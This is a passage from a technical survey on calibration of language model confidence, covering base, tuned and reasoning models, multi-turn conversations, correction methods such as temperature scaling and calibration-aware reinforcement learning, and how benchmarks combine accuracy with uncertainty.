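|---|---|
| Base, short answer or sentence | Good in nearly all cases |
| Base, reasoning | Underconfident in mathematics |
| Tuned, short answer or sentence | Often poor, usually overconfident |
| Tuned, reasoning | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered directly, even those with a billion parameters or fewer were generally well calibrated. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, which the researchers used as a proxy for scale because few developers publish their training details. By contrast, the calibration of base models' option probabilities has usually improved with size.

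An overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its share of wrong answers, so the maximum possible error is lower for a more accurate model. Apart from that limit, calibration error had little relationship to accuracy.

To separate the effects of SFT and DPO, the researchers compared three related models: the base model Mistral-7B, a version of Zephyr trained with SFT alone, and a version trained with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly calibrated, while the SFT version stayed much closer to the base model. This result fits the theory, because SFT keeps the next-token loss, but it comes from only one model family.

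This seems to conflict with studies in which SFT alone made option probabilities overconfident, but those studies used different measures and different training. The link to loss applies to new questions, and a model trained too long on a small dataset can get worse at those while its training loss still falls. That may be why the LLaMA-7B models of Zhu and colleagues became less calibrated with each pass through the data.

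**Underconfidence in reasoning** comes partly from scoring the most common answer among many sampled solutions. Suppose 30 of 50 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 contain different mistakes, so semantic confidence is 60%. If this happens on every problem, the most common answer is always right and the model is underconfident by 40 points. But a user who sees just one of the 50 solutions will get the right answer 60% of the time, which matches the confidence. An evaluator should decide whether the user will receive the most common answer or a single solution.

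Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition about prediction by training small LoRA adapters to predict a model's distribution of final answers directly from the question. They used GSM8K and five Qwen2.5 base models, each with three styles of answer, for 15 cases in all. Calibration was good where the adapter predicted the distribution well. Prediction and calibration were both poor in all the reasoning cases and for the smallest model's full-sentence answers.

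The smallest model is more informative than the reasoning prompts, which differ from the other prompts in many ways. It was badly calibrated even without reasoning, as the theory would predict from its adapter's poor result, and is an exception to the finding that small base models are calibrated. The test needs no answer key, so an evaluator could use it to look for likely calibration problems on ungraded questions, but 15 cases from one model family don't establish how reliable it is.

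### Confidence in reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before they answer. Most studies of these models use verbalized confidence, so they don't directly test the claim about semantic confidence.

The most favorable evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned counterparts on six sets of 1,000 questions. All the models had about 32 billion parameters. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models had better ECE, Brier scores and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons.

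The table gives results for three pairs on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions. The last column shows estimated average confidence, assuming that the models were overconfident at every level.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 | 0.81 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 | 0.69 |
| GLM-4 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 | 0.89 |
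| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 | 0.78 |
| EXAONE-3.5 Instruct | 0.511 | 0.302 | 0.721 | 0.81 |
| EXAONE-Deep (reasoning) | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.743 | 0.74 |

All three reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts, so better accuracy can't explain their lower ECE. They were less confident, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. They were still far too confident, and the ECE difference for EXAONE is small enough to be noise.

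The count of 33 is also somewhat uncertain, because the main tables give identical results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, to three decimal places on every dataset and measure. One set of figures is probably a copying error, which would put six of the 36 comparisons in doubt.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to the models considering alternatives and returning to earlier steps as they reason. Calibration improved steadily as the chain of thought went on, and removing those behaviors made it worse. Ordinary tuned models also improved when examples in the prompt led them to reason this way.

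Other studies found that more reasoning made models too confident. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Between the low and high settings, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so calibration error equals average confidence. The result therefore shows that the models grew more confident in their wrong answers, but it leaves out any benefit on questions they got right.

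*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash different limits on reasoning length. The model had to predict how confident experts were in statements about climate science and causes of cancer. On the climate statements, its predictions were 6 points too high without reasoning and 21.3 points too high with a limit of 384 tokens. On the cancer statements, they were 15.6 points too high without reasoning and 35.6 points too high with a limit of 320 tokens. This task tests knowledge of expert opinion, so a model could do badly at it and still judge its own answers well.

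These findings are compatible because Yoon and colleagues compared different models, or different modes of one model, whereas the other two studies varied how much a given model reasoned. A reasoning model may be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still become overconfident when it reasons for longer.

**Training on correctness alone** is another reason to expect overconfidence. In RLVR, a correct answer usually gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. Suppose that, on some type of question, one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that gives the two answers in those proportions averages 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, while a model that always gives the first averages 0.60. The reward therefore pushes semantic confidence toward 100%, though accuracy can't exceed 60%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that such training can concentrate a model's probability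 on a single output, and that it rewards guessing.

Several 2026 methods therefore make confidence part of the training goal. *RL-ARC* (2026) adds a reward, based on the Brier score, for the confidence the model states during its reasoning and with its answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, because changes that improve accuracy in overconfident models tend to worsen calibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also treats calibration as something developers must train for, and reports that its method improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and programming.

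Training a model to state calibrated confidence can be harder when starting from a tuned model. If the model nearly always states the same few confidence levels, reinforcement learning has little variation to learn from. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to teach the model to use a wider range of confidence levels, with targets taken from its own sampled answers. This improved calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

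### Conversation when the user disagrees

There is little evidence on conversation. In Ye and colleagues' dialogue task, the model only chooses among prewritten replies. Two studies from 2026 measured confidence over several turns, but both used scripted users and short factual answers, and both tested only instruction-tuned models, with no base models for comparison.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked the model a question in the first turn and tried to get it to change its answer in the second, using a persuasive reply drawn at random from a set. They calculated ECE separately for each turn. The table shows the change in ECE from the first turn to the second, with confidence taken from the average probability of the answer's tokens.

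| Model | TriviaQA ECE (%) | SciQ ECE (%) | Natural Questions ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 → 26.4 | 7.3 → 21.6 | 24.1 → 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.1 → 33.4 | 12.1 → 24.2 | 34.1 → 49.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.2 → 15.5 | 15.0 → 21.1 | 22.4 → 26.2 |

The researchers also tried verbalized confidence, P(True), agreement among samples and two corrected scores. Across the six measures, three models and three datasets, ECE rose in 51 of 54 cases. The average increase was about 10 points for Llama and Qwen and 3 for Gemma.

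In the Llama tests, many more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In 23.7% of the conversations where confidence rose, the answer changed from right to wrong. A rise in confidence after a user objects is therefore poor evidence that the new answer is better.

A second experiment in the same study, run for a different purpose, suggests a simple precaution, which is to recalculate the probability of each turn's answer with only the original question before it. With this shorter prompt, Llama's second-turn ECE was 8.1%, compared with 26.4% on TriviaQA with the full conversation. For Qwen it was 24.7% instead of 33.4%, and for Gemma 10.3% instead of 15.5%. (The study doesn't name the dataset for the shorter prompt, but other figures suggest TriviaQA.) Much of the extra overconfidence seems to come from the conversation itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues likewise improved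 calibration by moving an answer into a new conversation.

Results from later turns are harder to interpret because, in the main comparison, the researchers ended each conversation once the model changed its answer. The third and later turns therefore include only conversations in which the model had not yet changed its answer. The questions in those conversations may be easier than average, or the model's answers firmer.

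### Conversation when the user gives more information

A user can also help by adding details. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, using guessing games and quiz questions that gave the model one clue per turn and required a guess after each. One game, in which the answer was a city, had 1,625 turns about 223 cities.

Their measure, InfoECE, groups turns by how far the conversation has progressed and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the $B$ groups:

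$$\text{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b|$$

InfoECE groups answers by stage of the conversation, whereas ordinary ECE groups them by confidence. Overconfident and underconfident answers within a stage can therefore cancel out. A low InfoECE shows that average confidence is right at each stage, but individual confidences may still be wrong.

The researchers also introduced P(Sufficient), which resembles P(True) but concerns whether the clues so far are enough to show that the proposed answer is the only possible one. The table gives results for the city game.

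| Model | Accuracy (%) | InfoECE (%): stated confidence | Agreement among samples | P(True) | P(Sufficient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 | 74.9 | 38.1 | 67.1 | 35.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.6 | 65.5 | 56.9 | 80.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.9 | 48.7 | 50.5 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 16.1 | 67.0 | 68.9 | 57.6 | 28.3 |

Most of the errors are very large. Early clues fit many cities, so guesses are usually wrong, but the models remain confident in them. P(Sufficient) does better here because it directly estimates whether other answers are still possible. It isn't strictly a measure of correctness, though, since a lucky guess should have a low P(Sufficient) even though it is right.

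Larger models were more accurate, but agreement among their samples was worse calibrated in seven of eight comparisons across the four datasets. Semantic confidence is a similar measure, and size made little difference to its calibration, but that finding was for base models answering directly. These four models are all instruction-tuned, so the two results need not conflict.

Confidence should rise only when a conversation adds information. To check whether length alone raised it, the researchers replaced a real clue with an empty exchange, such as "Is this a valid hint?" followed by "Yes." In the city game, P(True) rose after such an exchange by 11.8 points for the smaller Llama model and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model. P(Sufficient) usually fell or stayed about level, which is better. But for the larger Qwen model, it fell by 11.8 points after an empty exchange and 13.0 after a real clue,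 so it didn't distinguish the two.

The games leave out much of ordinary conversation. They include no changes of subject, misunderstandings or corrections, and the tested models can't choose what to ask. A language model helped generate the clues for the two guessing games, and the researchers kept only games that ended in a correct answer.

Finally, the researchers put the same clues into a single summary. Accuracy changed by less than one point on average, but confidence often changed a lot. For Qwen2.5 7B in a game of twenty questions, average P(Sufficient) fell from 63.1% to 13.2%. A confidence score tuned on single prompts may therefore be badly wrong in a conversation that contains the same information. An evaluator should calibrate it on conversations in the format users will see, and report the error for each turn.

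## Correcting a fine-tuned model's confidence

The remedies for an overconfident model differ in how much access they require. A customer of a closed model may have only its answers and some questions with an answer key. Someone who can read the option probabilities can rescale them, and someone with the weights can train the model further. (Presenting the answer as the user's, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did, requires none of these.)

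| Remedy | What it requires | Can it change the model's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table or separate classifier | Answers marked right or wrong | No |
| Temperature scaling | The same, plus the probability of every option | No |
| Adaptive temperature scaling | Example responses and the model's internal activations | No |
| Probe trained on a weakened copy | The weights and easy questions with answers | No |
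| Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning | The weights and training data | Yes |

### Labeled examples only

The simplest correction is a lookup table. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on 200 questions with known answers and gets 140 right. The evaluator replaces every later 95% with 70%, and replaces each other confidence level with the accuracy measured at that level. This corrects average confidence on similar questions, but if the model says 95% almost every time, the corrected figures still do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

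A separate classifier can do more to correct a model's confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The trained model was right 63% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37, so it was apparently almost 100% sure of every answer. They then trained a second Qwen2.5-7B to predict from the question and written solution whether each answer was right. ECE fell to 0.07, and AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.66.

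The classifier reads only text, so the same method should work on a closed model. However, the method requires running a second large model for every answer, and much of the benefit disappeared on new tasks. The classifier's ECE averaged 0.24 and its AUROC averaged 0.58 across six other datasets.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling requires the probability of every option. If the original probabilities are $p_1, \dots, p_K$, the new ones are

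$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{1/T}}.$$

An evaluator can adjust a model's confidence by raising each answer's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this gives the same result as dividing the raw scores by $T$, so the evaluator doesn't need the raw scores. Evaluators usually choose the $T$ that minimizes the average of $-\log p(T)$ over a set of labeled questions, where $p(T)$ is the adjusted probability of the correct answer.

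That average has a single lowest point as long as the model gets at least one of the questions wrong. If it gets them all right, the average keeps falling as $T$ approaches 0, and the procedure makes the model completely certain. This is a danger when the calibration set is small. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping $T$ at 1 or above, so that the correction can never increase confidence.

This worked example uses the tuned model from the earlier comparison that became more confident but still separated easy questions from hard ones. On 60 easy questions, it gives its top answer a probability of 0.98 and gets 54 right. On 40 hard questions, it gives the four options probabilities of 0.94, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.015, and those options are correct 20, 12, 4 and 4 times.

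The best temperature is about 2, which means taking the square root of each probability and dividing by the sum of the square roots. For the hard questions, the square roots are 0.970, 0.173, 0.122 and 0.122. They add up to 1.388, so the top answer's new probability is 0.970/1.388, or 0.70.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Confidence before | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
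| Confidence with $T = 2$ | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| ECE before | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| ECE with $T = 2$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

Average confidence is now close to accuracy, but the model is underconfident on easy questions and still overconfident on hard ones. No single temperature can correct both. AUROC stays at 0.75 because the model is still more confident on the easy questions.

Temperature scaling never changes the chosen answer or the order of the options within a question. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only linear rescaling of the scores that always preserves the chosen answer. More flexible versions, which give each option its own multiplier or offset, can change the model's answers and need more data to fit. Temperature scaling can slightly change the confidence ranking of answers across different questions and the size of prediction sets, but it can't add information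 about which answers are wrong. It also can't lower the probability of the top option among four below 0.25, even on questions where the model does worse than chance.

### The best temperature differs by task

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested a version of their model that they had trained with RLHF. Its calibration looked very poor, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three evaluations. They warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

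Later evidence shows that one temperature often doesn't suit every task. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose temperatures for four models trained with DPO or RLHF, once using exam-style multiple-choice questions and once using Alpaca's general instructions. They tested both sets of temperatures on multiple-choice questions.

| Model | ECE before | $T$ from multiple choice | ECE | $T$ from Alpaca | ECE |
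|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.178 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |

Temperature scaling worked very well with labeled questions from the right task, but with Alpaca it left Tulu and Vicuna worse calibrated than they were without it, because it sharpened probabilities that were already too sharp. An evaluator should therefore choose the temperature again whenever the model or the task changes.

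### Adapting the temperature to the input

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid choosing a temperature for each task by adding a small network layer that predicts one for each token from the model's internal activations. All the candidates for a token share the same temperature, so their order doesn't change.

They trained the layer on Alpaca instructions with responses from GPT-4. When the model's top token matched the response, the loss rewarded giving it a high probability. When it didn't, the loss pushed the probabilities toward an even spread. Ordinary training would reward raising the correct token's probability in both cases, which can increase confidence on questions the model gets wrong.

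Each cell in the table gives ECE with no correction, with one temperature and with the adaptive version.

| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 0.298, 0.270, 0.125 | 0.221, 0.187, 0.069 | 0.507, 0.492, 0.197 |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 0.228, 0.175, 0.092 | 0.150, 0.065, 0.061 | 0.484, 0.443, 0.192 |
| Qwen-Chat 7B | 0.141, 0.093, 0.050 | 0.272, 0.269, 0.254 | 0.372, 0.313, 0.165 |

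None of the test questions came from Alpaca, so this is good evidence that the method transfers. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are less impressive. For the larger Llama model on TriviaQA, the adaptive version scored 0.200, the same as with no correction, while a single temperature scored 0.185. Accuracy was the same in all three cases, so the adaptive version must have become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, all three models would have had better Brier scores if they had given every answer a confidence equal to their overall accuracy.

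### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* corrects the model itself. The full objective has two parts. The first is the usual loss for predicting the correct answer letter. The second groups training questions by confidence, calculates each group's accuracy, and penalizes the squared difference between that accuracy and the model's top probability.

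The second part made little difference to the main method, so the reported results omit it and come from ordinary SFT on the correct letters. This can work because the SFT loss rewards accurate probabilities, which the model's earlier DPO or RLHF training didn't do.

The study trained four models on 3,000 questions from MMLU and two science and medical datasets. It tested them on other questions from the same datasets and on ARC-Challenge. The ECE columns show expected calibration error before correction, with temperature scaling, and after fine-tuning.

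| Model | ECE, same datasets | ECE, ARC | Accuracy (%), same datasets | Accuracy (%), ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 0.195, 0.113, 0.024 | 0.121, 0.068, 0.069 | 62.3 → 64.1 | 78.1 → 80.0 |
| Vicuna | 0.142, 0.060, 0.038 | 0.085, 0.022, 0.033 | 43.4 → 44.8 | 52.3 → 61.7 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.156, 0.067, 0.054 | 0.133, 0.116, 0.023 | 62.1 → 66.1 | 66.4 → 70.9 |
| Mistral | 0.201, 0.080, 0.065 | 0.132, 0.099, 0.042 | 63.3 → 65.1 | 75.7 → 78.6 |

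Fine-tuning improved both calibration and accuracy, and didn't noticeably harm the models' chat responses. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the fine-tuned models won against the original models between 46% and 62% of the time. ARC is a fairly easy test of transfer, since it also consists of science questions with lettered options. On ARC, temperature scaling did slightly better than fine-tuning for Vicuna and about as well for Tulu.

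A second version of the method kept the calibration penalty and also trained the models to predict the question text. Tulu's accuracy on the original datasets rose to 83.4%, with an ECE of 0.090. Its accuracy on ARC was 79.9%, no better than with the simpler version. Most of the extra gain was therefore specific to the training datasets.

Jin and colleagues got much worse results when they retested calibration-aware fine-tuning on the same four models. Even when the training and test questions came from the same multiple-choice collection, ECE was about 0.24 for every model. The two studies share several authors, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference. The retest used a learning rate twenty times as high and included the calibration penalty. It also raised accuracy more, by 5 points for Tulu instead of 2. The result looks like the overconfidence that Zhu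 and colleagues saw when they trained LLaMA-7B for too many epochs. A developer who uses the method should measure ECE during training and be ready to stop early.

### Training the model and its temperatures together

Jin and colleagues proposed their own method, CALM, in August 2026. It replaces the single temperature with a multiplier and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, and adjusts them together with the model's weights. The optimization has two levels:

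- The lower level trains the weights to predict the correct responses, given the current multipliers and offsets.
- The upper level changes the multipliers and offsets to maximize entropy on held-out inputs, while keeping the weights close to the best solution for the lower level.

The upper level needs no labels, but it always favors more entropy, whether or not the model is overconfident. Only the lower level prevents the probabilities from becoming too flat.

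The table shows results for models trained on Alpaca and tested on multiple-choice questions. The figures after training are means over three runs, with the standard deviation for ECE.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 0.178 | 0.110 ± 0.085 | 66.8 | 61.9 |
| Vicuna | 0.058 | 0.040 ± 0.002 | 44.7 | 45.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.112 | 0.089 ± 0.002 | 59.7 | 59.0 |
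| Mistral | 0.335 | 0.149 ± 0.121 | 59.8 | 51.1 |

The two largest improvements are also the least reliable, and accuracy fell in both cases. In the main results, which use one run per model, Mistral's ECE is 0.082, much better than its average. Jin and colleagues also seem to have chosen each model's learning rates using the same ECEs they report, which would make the method look better than it is. On five other benchmarks, Tulu's average accuracy fell by 5.8 points.

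When training and test questions came from the same collection, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than CALM for all four models. It also took less than a minute, while CALM took about two hours. CALM is therefore mainly of interest to people who don't have labeled questions from their own task.

It did somewhat better on written answers. After training on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, the models' mean ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.085 to 0.067. These figures use semantic confidence from 20 samples per question. With only 300 test questions, most of the differences for single models are too small to trust, but Mistral's ECE halved from 0.074 to 0.037.

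### Probes trained on a weakened model

In work published in May 2026, Hager and colleagues changed how they trained the original model's probe but left the model itself alone, so its accuracy can't change. They trained the probe on a weakened copy of the model and then used it on the original, because a strong model makes few errors on easy questions, and hard questions that it hasn't seen are expensive to write.

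The copies were weakened using dropout and unlearning. Dropout switches off random parts of the attention layers. Unlearning trains the model in reverse on a set of easy science questions, increasing its loss on them. The amount of weakening was chosen to make the probe's predictions vary most on easy questions, so no hard questions were needed to set it.

The table gives the ECE of an ordinary probe, a dropout probe and an unlearning probe, in that order. All three read the model's activations after it has answered.

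| Model | MMLU-Pro (hard) | GPQA (hard) | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.455, 0.100, 0.212 | 0.551, 0.179, 0.306 | 0.054, 0.199, 0.066 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.406, 0.274, 0.176 | 0.610, 0.533, 0.324 | 0.027, 0.014, 0.099 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.261, 0.086, 0.144 | 0.399, 0.237, 0.294 | 0.008, 0.181, 0.014 |

Both methods reduced ECE on the hard tests in every case. On ARC-Easy, dropout made the probes' confidence far too low for Llama and Phi-4. Phi-4 got 98% of those questions right, so an ECE of 0.181 must come from underconfidence.

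The dropout probes mostly just gave lower confidence scores. In five of the six hard comparisons, their AUROC was below that of the ordinary probe, and in four, their Brier score was worse than that of a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy. Calculating that constant requires labels from the hard test, so the probes are still useful when no such labels exist.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

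Damani and colleagues changed the RLVR reward so that it also depends on confidence. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons, answers, considers how uncertain it is and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = o - (q - o)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2.$$

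For any given answer, the model does best by stating $q = p$. It then earns $p^2$ on average, so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. An answer with a 40% chance averages at most 0.16.

Both terms of the reward are necessary. With only the Brier term, a model could earn the maximum by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score causes the same problem. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence.

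Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on HotpotQA and on mathematics. They removed relevant paragraphs from many HotpotQA questions, so the model had good reason to be unsure. The new tasks include trivia, science and commonsense questions.

| Training | ECE, same task | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Accuracy (%), same task | Accuracy (%), new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
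| HotpotQA, RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 63.0 | 53.9 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Mathematics, RLVR | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 72.9 | 52.5 |
| Mathematics, RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 72.7 | 50.9 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. On new tasks, the confidence of the model trained on HotpotQA also separated right answers from wrong ones better, which temperature scaling couldn't have achieved. The reward produced most of the improvement. Asking the RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty reduced its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis and wrote less than half as much.

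*RL-ARC*, from October 2026, has the model state a second confidence, this one about its reasoning. When the answer is right, the reward falls if the two confidences differ. When the answer is wrong, the reward falls as the model's confidence in its reasoning rises. The study trained three models on mathematics and tested them on six reasoning and factual datasets. Each cell gives results for RLVR, RLCR and RL-ARC.

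| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50, 0.20, 0.16 | 0.50, 0.54, 0.54 | 47.6, 46.0, 47.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48, 0.22, 0.17 | 0.55, 0.66, 0.69 | 47.2, 51.0, 51.6 |
| Llama-8B (trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs) | 0.53, 0.28, 0.19 | 0.52, 0.64, 0.64 | 40.5, 42.1, 43.3 |

The gain over RLCR seems to come from the extra penalty on wrong answers. Without that penalty, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE was 0.21. All of these methods require training the whole model with reinforcement learning, so they suit developers who already plan to do that.

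### A low ECE can hide useless confidence

A lower ECE can be misleading. RL-ARC cut Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on new tasks by two-thirds, but the model's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54). The model's Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time. The RLCR model that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics had a Brier score of 0.28 on new tasks.

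In an extreme case, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* trained a model with only the calibration penalty. Its ECE fell almost to zero, but its accuracy on four-option questions was 25%, no better than random guessing.

This can happen without a loss of accuracy. Any model that beats chance can keep its answers and reach a top-answer ECE of zero by giving them all the same confidence, equal to its accuracy, as the earlier model did with 70%. For top-answer ECE, this is a counterexample to the same study's argument that, above some level of accuracy, perfect calibration requires giving up correct answers.

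### Held-out tests of a repair

An evaluator needs three separate sets of labeled questions: one to fit the correction, one to choose its settings and one for the final test. The final test should also include at least one task not used in the first two steps.

| Held-out test | Result that counts against the repair |
|---|---|
| New questions from the same task | Temperature scaling with the same labels gives an equal or lower ECE |
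| A task with a different subject and format, without refitting | ECE is no lower than before the repair |
| An easy set and a hard set, scored separately | The model is underconfident on one and overconfident on the other |
| Brier score on each set | A constant confidence equal to the accuracy does as well |
| AUROC on each set | It is lower than before |
| Accuracy on the task and on unrelated benchmarks | It falls by more than the application can tolerate |
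| Several training runs, if the repair involves training | The runs differ by as much as the repair improves ECE |

If the correction also raises accuracy, the higher accuracy may account for part of the fall in ECE, and a comparison on questions matched for accuracy can help separate the two effects. For a single application with a few hundred labeled questions, temperature scaling is the sensible first step. Retraining is worthwhile mainly when confidence must be reliable on tasks without labels, or when the original confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

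## Reporting accuracy and uncertainty in one benchmark

Evaluators commonly report accuracy and uncertainty in one of four ways, and the choice can change how the same models rank.

| Way of reporting | Example | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate columns | Accuracy next to ECE, entropy or set size | Whichever measure the evaluator chose | Readers must weigh the columns themselves |
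| Combined score | Accuracy divided by set size | Prediction sets | One number doesn't show which part changed |
| Proper score | Brier score | A numerical confidence for every answer | Models with very different accuracy can tie |
| Penalty for errors | 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0 for declining | A model that is free to decline | The ranking depends on the penalty |

### Dividing accuracy by set size

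The first version of the benchmark by Ye and colleagues introduced a combined score called uncertainty-aware accuracy, or UAcc:

$$\text{UAcc} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{set size}} \times \sqrt{\text{number of options}}$$

The square root of six, the number of options, is 2.449. Qwen-14B, with an average accuracy of 74.00% and an average set size of 2.17, scores 74.00/2.17 × 2.449, or about 83.5. Llama-2-7B, with an average accuracy of 46.53% and an average set size of 3.09, scores about 36.9.

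UAcc looks like a percentage but can exceed 100. A model whose prediction sets always contained only the correct option would score 245, and Qwen-14B's published score on CosmosQA is 157.52. UAcc is higher than accuracy whenever the average set has fewer than 2.449 options. This threshold depends on the number of answer options in each question, and adding two that are never correct raises it from 2 to 2.449.

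UAcc also counts accuracy twice. A more accurate model usually needs smaller sets to reach 90% coverage, so higher accuracy raises the numerator and lowers the denominator. Qwen-14B is 1.6 times as accurate as Llama-2-7B, but its UAcc is 2.3 times as high. Accuracy probably explains most of that extra difference too, since ranking the eleven models by LAC set size gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

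The published averages for these two models, 102.28 and 38.71, are higher than 83.5 and 36.9 because Ye and colleagues calculate UAcc for each task, prompt and scoring rule and then average the results. This method raises the score when set sizes vary. For example, Qwen-14B has an accuracy of 91.00% on HellaSwag, and its sets average 1.01 options under LAC and 3.03 under APS. The resulting UAcc scores are 221 and 74, which average 147. Using the mean set size of 2.02 would give 110.

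Averaging UAcc across tasks can rank the worse model higher. Llama-2-13B has higher average accuracy than Qwen-7B (60.42% against 59.87%) and smaller average prediction sets (2.56 against 2.63), but its average UAcc is lower (61.07 against 64.34). Very high scores on a few tasks, especially CosmosQA, raise Qwen-7B's average UAcc.

UAcc also depends on the scoring rule, because the rule affects set size. On CosmosQA, Qwen-72B was more accurate than Qwen-14B but had a lower UAcc, probably because its APS sets were large. With the plain prompt, the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and 13B were more accurate than their base versions but had lower UAcc, so a reader who saw only UAcc would think that tuning had simply made them worse.

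The abstract of Ye and colleagues' 2024 NeurIPS version no longer mentions UAcc. It keeps the three findings about accuracy, size and tuning, which don't require a combined score.

### What a proper score adds

A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, is proper, but UAcc isn't. The table uses the three models from the first worked example, each of which got seven of ten four-option questions right, and assumes LAC sets with 90% coverage.

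| | Always 70% confident | Always 90% confident | 80% when right, 60% when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average set size | 4 | 4 | 1.9 |
| UAcc | 35 | 35 | 74 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.136 |

UAcc is higher for the third model, as it should be, because that model separates right answers from wrong ones. But the first two models get the same score, although one is perfectly calibrated and the other is overconfident by 20 points.

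The Brier score shouldn't be reported alone either. A model that is right 30% of the time and always 30% confident scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, the same as the first model in the table. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy, but the more accurate one is far more useful. Reporting accuracy next to the Brier score distinguishes them, and adding ECE and AUROC shows whether a poor Brier score comes from bad calibration or weak discrimination.

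### How a penalty sets the price of guessing

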